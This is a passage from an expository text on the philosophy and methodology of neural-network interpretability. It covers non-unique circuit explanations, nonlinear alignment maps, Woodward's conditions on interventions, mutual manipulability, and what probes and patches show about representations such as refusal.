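As the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches under interchange interventions grew from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the ambiguity but did not eliminate it.

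The totals may overstate how much some of these explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But if one neuron computes a value and a neuron in the next layer copies it, both locations could be correct. Two circuits may also differ only because one includes a redundant unit, as in the hand-built network. Neither possibility explains how two different algorithms could both pass the interchange tests.

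It is uncertain how far these results apply to large networks, where nobody can check every candidate. Méloux and colleagues examined a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers that each reproduced the behaviour of those layers. Those layers were only three neurons wide, so this does not show how much ambiguity a large language model contains.

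One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it is useful for predicting and controlling a network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Rival explanations of a network, however, may agree only on the tests researchers have run. In the hand-built network, a circuit of p and q reproduces every answer, but someone who thought it was the whole mechanism would wrongly expect the network to fail without p.

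Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to justify leaving parts out of an explanation. The circuit of p and q would not meet this requirement, because changing r can change the answer. They also considered preferring the simplest explanation, but this did not narrow the choice to one explanation in their experiments. A slightly larger circuit may also describe the network better than a smaller one.

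### Aligning a network with almost any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses a linear map to match a network's activations to the variables of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can take any form, provided it is reversible. If φ is the map, the researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate φ(h) for the original input and for a second input.
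2. Replace the entries for one variable with those from the second input.
3. Apply φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations, and let the network continue.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on φ, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five assumptions:

- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one could with texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
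- In every layer, some pattern of activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough suitably arranged neurons to match the steps of the algorithm in order.
- The network already solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each activation identifies the input that produced it. The map can therefore act as a lookup table that finds the input from the activation and assigns the value the algorithm would have calculated. After the swap, the inverse map can choose an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. Because a sufficiently powerful map can produce perfect agreement in this way, that agreement is no evidence of how the network normally solves the task.

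Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable, although the third can fail in theory. They show that the second almost always holds in transformers with random weights, if one ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. But a random network does not normally solve the task, so the theorem does not cover it, and the evidence about random networks comes from experiments.

In one experiment, small networks received two pairs of items and answered "yes" if the items matched in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they matched in only one. With linear maps, an algorithm that first compares the items in each pair agreed much less with the third layer than with earlier layers, which seemed to show where the network made the comparisons. With nonlinear maps, agreement was almost perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights.

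Another algorithm, which copies the first item before calculating the answer, scored only about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small to learn the required transformation. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that a researcher can find it by training on a limited set of examples.

They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task from the GPT-2 circuit study, in which a model must name the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned and answers with the other one. Nonlinear maps achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy in versions of the models with random weights. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task, but less accurately.

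### Restricting and checking the map

The theorem does not apply when the map is limited to linear functions. In the largest Pythia model, a complex nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The linear map's score followed the model's performance more closely and approached 100% only in the fully trained model.

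But a linear map may miss a variable that the network stores in a nonlinear form, and researchers have found evidence of such variables. A linear map can also help solve the task, since its score was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant variables are linear. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for a better score, a problem that also arose with probes.

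Researchers can also test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing in the language task, the nonlinear map scored poorly on the new names, so it was not a general way to identify the algorithm's variable. In their main experiments, however, the maps worked on held-out examples, so the test examples need to differ from the training examples in a way that exposes memorisation.

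A third check is to train the same kind of map on a randomly initialised network, as researchers do with probes. In the Pythia experiment, the nonlinear map also achieves a perfect score on a random model, so its perfect score on the trained model is unconvincing. There is more reason to take the linear map's score seriously. Méloux and colleagues, in their later paper on dead salmons, support such comparisons but call them a very low bar. Two incompatible explanations of a trained network could both do better than any explanation of a random one.

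Finally, researchers can plant a mechanism in a network and check whether a method detects it, as Liu and Chen did with hidden pathways. They needed the planted pathways to measure how many cases their test missed. However, a method that finds the kinds of pathway they planted may still miss a mechanism that develops during training.

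## How far an intervention supports a claim about mechanism

Lesions, stimulation and activation patching all change a system from outside, but they don't support causal claims equally well. Philosophers of science have worked out the conditions a manipulation must meet to show that one thing causes another. Even a manipulation that meets these conditions can leave open what a part does and how it works with other parts.

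### Woodward's conditions

According to *interventionism*, a theory that the philosopher James Woodward developed in detail, X causes Y if an ideal intervention on X would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives two examples of manipulations that are not ideal. In the first, a barometer predicts storms because air pressure affects both. If an experimenter looks up the air pressure and sets the dial to match, the dial will still predict storms, although it doesn't cause them. In the second, giving patients a drug helps them recover, but only through a placebo effect.

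Woodward's 2003 definition, which Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, quote and examine, excludes both cases. Slightly simplified, an intervention I on X with respect to Y must meet three conditions:

1. I causes X and overrides X's usual causes.
2. I affects Y only through X.
3. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by a route other than X.

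The experimenter with the barometer violates the third condition, because her choice depends on the air pressure. The drug trial violates the second. The methods used on brains and networks meet the conditions to different degrees:

| Condition | Lesion | Electrical stimulation | Activation patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides the target's usual causes | Yes, if no target cells survive | No, because the neurons still respond to their other inputs | Yes, because the new value replaces the old one |
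| Affects the outcome only through the target | Not if it cuts fibres passing through | Not if the current activates other areas | Yes, if it changes only the target |
| Is independent of other causes | Yes, if assigned at random, but often not for strokes | Yes, if the trials are chosen at random | Yes, if the same input runs with and without the patch |

Strokes often violate the third condition because the disease that caused the stroke may also have damaged other parts of the brain. Stimulation fails to override other inputs, but this is less serious because the experimenter can apply the current on randomly chosen trials, so that those inputs are similar, on average, with and without the current.

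A patch comes closest to the ideal if the target is what the researcher thinks it is. But a direction she labels "refusal" might also carry information about politeness. Patching it would then be a clean intervention on the direction but not on refusal.

### What an ideal intervention leaves open

Woodward's conditions exclude effects that bypass the target, but not side effects that pass through it. In Otchy and colleagues' finches, the disruption of HVC resulted from silencing the target area, so the experiment could meet all three conditions. It would then show that silencing the area impairs song, but it wouldn't follow that the area helps to produce each song. Compensation also begins with the change to the target, so a lesion that affects only its target can leave a behaviour unchanged even if the damaged part normally contributes to it.

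Woodward's conditions also do not require an intervention to put the target in a state that it would reach naturally. A patch that acts through a hidden pathway still causes the change in the network's output, so the conditions cannot settle the dispute over subspace patching. To learn how a network works on ordinary inputs, researchers need further evidence that those inputs produce similar activations with the same effect.

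### Mutual manipulability

To explain a behaviour by its mechanism, researchers also need to know which parts of the system belong to that mechanism. In 2007, the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test called *mutual manipulability*. A part belongs to the mechanism if changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and making the whole perform the behaviour changes the part.

Baumgartner and Gebharter illustrate the test with the Mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves when touched. Certain cells suddenly release potassium ions, the pressure in the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. To test whether the potassium release is part of the mechanism, a researcher could block the cells' potassium channels and see whether the leaves still move. She could also touch the plant and check whether the cells release potassium.

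In neuroscience, lesions and stimulation test whether a part of the brain affects a behaviour. Giving an animal a task while recording from the part tests whether the behaviour engages it. Recording can therefore supply half of the evidence that mutual manipulability requires. For example, recordings show that delay conditioning engages the rabbit's hippocampus, but lesions show that the rabbit can learn to blink without it.

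Craver also proposes that a part is irrelevant if it fails both tests, which leaves open what to conclude when it passes only one. In the toy system, B passes only the recording test. G passes the intervention test but fails the recording test, because its value is 1 whatever the stimulus. Baumgartner and Gebharter interpret Craver as requiring a part to pass both tests. That reading rightly excludes B, but it also excludes G, even though A's evidence cannot reach the output without G.

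G would pass the recording test if the experimenter compared performing the task with resting, and G were zero at rest. The result therefore depends on which conditions the experimenter compares. Similarly, an fMRI contrast misses an area that is equally active in both conditions.

Passing both tests is not always enough either. The misleading direction in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network passes both, yet the network does not use it. A researcher also needs to show that the change the task produces in a part is the same change that affects the behaviour.

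### Whether a whole can change without its parts

Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that mutual manipulability is incompatible with the theory of intervention on which Craver based it. Their argument, in outline, is:

1. A whole cannot change its behaviour unless at least one of its parts changes too.
2. Anything that causes a change in the whole's behaviour therefore also causes a change in a part.
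3. The whole's behaviour does not cause the part's behaviour, because the part's behaviour is a component of it.
4. The cause must therefore reach the part by a route that does not pass through the whole's behaviour, which violates Woodward's second condition.

Touching a Mimosa causes both the leaf movement and the potassium release, so it is not an ideal intervention on the movement with respect to the potassium. If no ideal intervention on a whole's behaviour with respect to a part is possible, no part can pass Craver's test, and mechanisms have no components. Krickel summarises the problem as an apparent inconsistency in using a theory of causation to define a relation that is supposed to be non-causal. The objection does not apply to interventions on the parts, because a part can change without changing the whole's behaviour.

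The philosopher Bert Leuridan responded by accepting that parts and wholes cause each other. But this would be an unusual kind of causation, in which the leaf movement and the potassium release affect each other instantly while happening in the same place.

In 2011, Woodward revised his definition so that an intervention on a whole may also affect the parts on which its behaviour depends. This makes Craver's second test possible. But Baumgartner and Gebharter show that the revised definition again implies that the whole and its parts cause each other, which contradicts the third step of the argument.

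One proposal is to require that a cause can be changed strictly before its effect changes. The potassium release and the leaf movement overlap in time, so neither would count as a cause of the other. This removes the contradiction but creates a problem of evidence. If every intervention on the whole also acts on its parts, the intervention alone could explain why the whole and the parts change together, even if the supposed parts played no role in the whole's behaviour.

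Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore look for a pattern across many interventions. They call an intervention *fat-handed* if it affects an outcome by more than one route. If touching a Mimosa affected its cells and moved its leaves as two unrelated effects, researchers should eventually find something that moves the leaves without affecting the cells. If everything that moves the leaves also affects the cells, the best explanation is that what happens in the cells is part of the movement. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, call this the "No De-Coupling" account. *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms* also uses fat-handed interventions to explain how levels are related without causation between them. The evidence is never conclusive, because the next experiment might find an exception.

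Baumgartner and Gebharter's objection seems less serious for most experiments. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich describe mutual manipulability as an analysis of how experiments across levels establish that a part is relevant. Such experiments rarely need to manipulate a whole behaviour directly. In the MT experiments, for example, the moving dots affected the neurons, and stimulating the neurons affected the monkeys' choices. Both are ordinary causal relations, so the objection does not undermine either result, though it does affect what philosophers can mean by calling the neurons part of the mechanism.

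### What three kinds of evidence show about refusal

The refusal example from Joshi and colleagues also shows which conclusions the evidence at each of Pearl's levels does not support.

Even if refusal is decodable from the activations h of one layer, that layer may not compute refusal, and the model may not represent refusal there. An earlier layer may have detected something else, such as violent vocabulary, that affects h and separately makes the model refuse.

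If replacing h makes the model refuse more often, the result does not show that only this layer has that effect, or that the intervention will work on new *jailbreaks* (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards).

Joshi and colleagues call a direction that reliably shifts behaviour a "control handle". Steering a model along such a direction may increase refusals even if the direction mixes several concepts. If refusal and politeness always varied together in the data, no analysis of those data could separate them. A researcher would need cases in which one changed without the other. Joshi and colleagues compare this problem to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and the difference shows only when someone brings a magnet near them.

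A researcher may find which change to h would have stopped one successful jailbreak. To extend that conclusion to other prompts, she still needs a model of how the relevant variables are related.

Even for a single run, whether a model would have refused a prompt without a particular attention head depends on how a researcher treats the later layers when ablating the head. Suppose the model refuses because the logit for refusing is 0.3 higher than the logit for complying, and the head contributes 0.5 to this difference. If the later layers can respond to the ablation, they may restore 0.3 of the lost 0.5. The difference then falls to 0.1, and the model still refuses. If the researcher holds the later layers at their original activations, the difference falls to −0.2 and the model complies.

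### From decodable information to organisation

Hu and colleagues propose a series of questions that lead from a correlation to an account of a mechanism:

| Question | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Is the information represented? | Decode it from the activity |
| Does the system use it? | Remove or alter it selectively and check whether later computation changes as expected |
| What causal role does the part have? | Predict where and when an intervention will have effects, and what it will leave unchanged |
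| How do the parts work together? | Perturb particular parts and paths and measure the quantities that should depend on them |

These questions have no fixed order, and later answers may change earlier ones. Hu and colleagues also advise researchers to treat their choice of what to study as a hypothesis. In one experiment on the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode information about a task after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for it. Someone who tested only the selective neurons might have missed how the area organises that information.

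Researchers should also look for what stays the same across conditions. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithms of some language-model circuits remain fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, even though the components that carry them out change. Sparse autoencoders trained separately may also find different individual features but the same larger subspaces. A claim about an algorithm may therefore apply to other models even when a claim about a particular attention head does not.

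Researchers can use these principles to choose the next question, but not to judge how much evidence is enough to answer it. For example, a small network computing XOR passed every interchange test for two different algorithms. Testing specific predictions could have revealed which algorithm it used only if the two led to different predictions.

### When activity counts as a representation

Hu and colleagues call information "represented" if an observer can decode it. Philosophers usually require more. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, cite three criteria from a 2023 paper by Harding. A pattern of activation represents a feature if

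- it carries information about the feature,
- it influences the model's behaviour in a way that is relevant to the task, and
- it can misrepresent the feature.

Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. With the right equipment, an observer could work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but this would not be evidence that the pond represents the word. A probe tests only whether a network meets the first criterion. For the second, they require an intervention whose effects fit the proposed representation and do not just come from disturbing the network.

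The experiment on Othello-GPT provides some evidence on all three criteria. The probes address the first and the edits address the second. The edits also bear on the third, because they made the encoded board differ from the one the actual moves had produced, and the model then favoured moves that would be legal on the false board. One would expect this from a model that could misrepresent the board and act on the mistake. But the researchers created the error themselves. The evidence would be stronger if the model made an illegal move without any intervention and the decoded board contained an error that explained the move.

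Calling the encoded board false assumes that it is supposed to match the real one. Whether it is depends on what the activity is *for*, which we may be unable to determine by intervening on the trained model.

### Two senses of function

A part's function may be what it currently contributes to a system or what it was selected or trained to do. The sound a heart makes as it pumps blood contributes to a doctor's diagnosis, but hearts were not selected for making it.

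Lesions, stimulation and patches measure what a part currently contributes, but they cannot by themselves show why the part exists. If two networks had identical weights, one through training and the other by chance, every intervention would have the same effect in both, even though only the first had been trained to do anything.

In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) use "function" to mean what a system is optimised to do. Engineers know the function of a language model as a whole because they choose its training objective, which is mainly to predict the next token. This objective can help predict the model's behaviour without any study of its internal activity. A system optimised to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. When researchers asked GPT-4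 to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. It also decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words.

But knowing the objective of the whole network does not reveal the function of each part. Training can leave side effects, as evolution can. Researchers can test whether training favoured a feature by intervening on the training itself, which biologists can seldom do with evolution. Ravichander and colleagues did something similar when they made tense useless for a network's task. Tense remained about as decodable as before, which suggests that its usefulness for the task was not why the network encoded it.

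### Causal inference without manipulation

Some causal claims are well supported even though nobody can perform the relevant intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides. Nobody can move the moon, and any physical process that did so might also affect the tides directly, for example if it involved another massive object. But Newtonian physics predicts how the tides would differ if the moon's pull changed and everything else stayed the same.

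An intervention does not have to involve a person. A natural process that changes X and meets Woodward's conditions is as informative as a laboratory manipulation. Lepperød and colleagues used the brief period after a spike as a natural experiment. This period comes close to meeting the conditions but does not fully meet the third, so they had to correct for earlier activity.

These examples show that researchers can sometimes learn what causes what without manipulating a system, if they have good evidence about what an intervention would do. Theory sometimes provides that evidence in neuroscience too. Hou and colleagues, for example, relied on the established fact that neurons must spike to affect distant areas. But neuroscientists cannot yet use theory to predict how the rest of a monkey's decision network will respond to the loss of LIP as reliably as physicists can predict the tides.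 Researchers can study a simpler system instead, such as a small network, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that small-scale models may leave out processes that matter in the full-sized system.

### Whether known weights make interventions unnecessary

The case for doing without interventions is stronger for artificial networks. An engineer who knows all the weights has a complete causal model and can in principle work out the effect of any change. If an output is 3h₁ + 2h₂, raising h₁ from 2 to 5 must raise the output by 9. If the weight on h₁ is zero and there is no other route, h₁ cannot affect the output, no matter what a probe finds in it. The limits that Pearl's hierarchy places on observational data do not apply here, because the weights contain information that recordings of activity lack.

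In a large nonlinear network, deriving the effect of a new activation usually means calculating every later layer with that activation in place, which is the same calculation as activation patching. An engineer who knows the weights can therefore avoid a separate experiment only by doing the experiment on paper. Knowing the weights also does not make probing sufficient, because a probe on one layer does not use the weights of later layers.

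Knowing the effect of every intervention on a system would not explain how it works. Millière and Buckner point out that one could describe a language model completely as an enormous mathematical function, but that this description would not explain its behaviour in a particular context. They use the term "re-description fallacy" for treating a statement such as "it only multiplies matrices" as if it settled how the model is organised. To explain the behaviour, one would have to find which groups of activations act together and what operations they perform. Jonas and Kording could simulate the effect of disabling any transistor in the processor, but their list of which games failed did not show that the chip contained adders.
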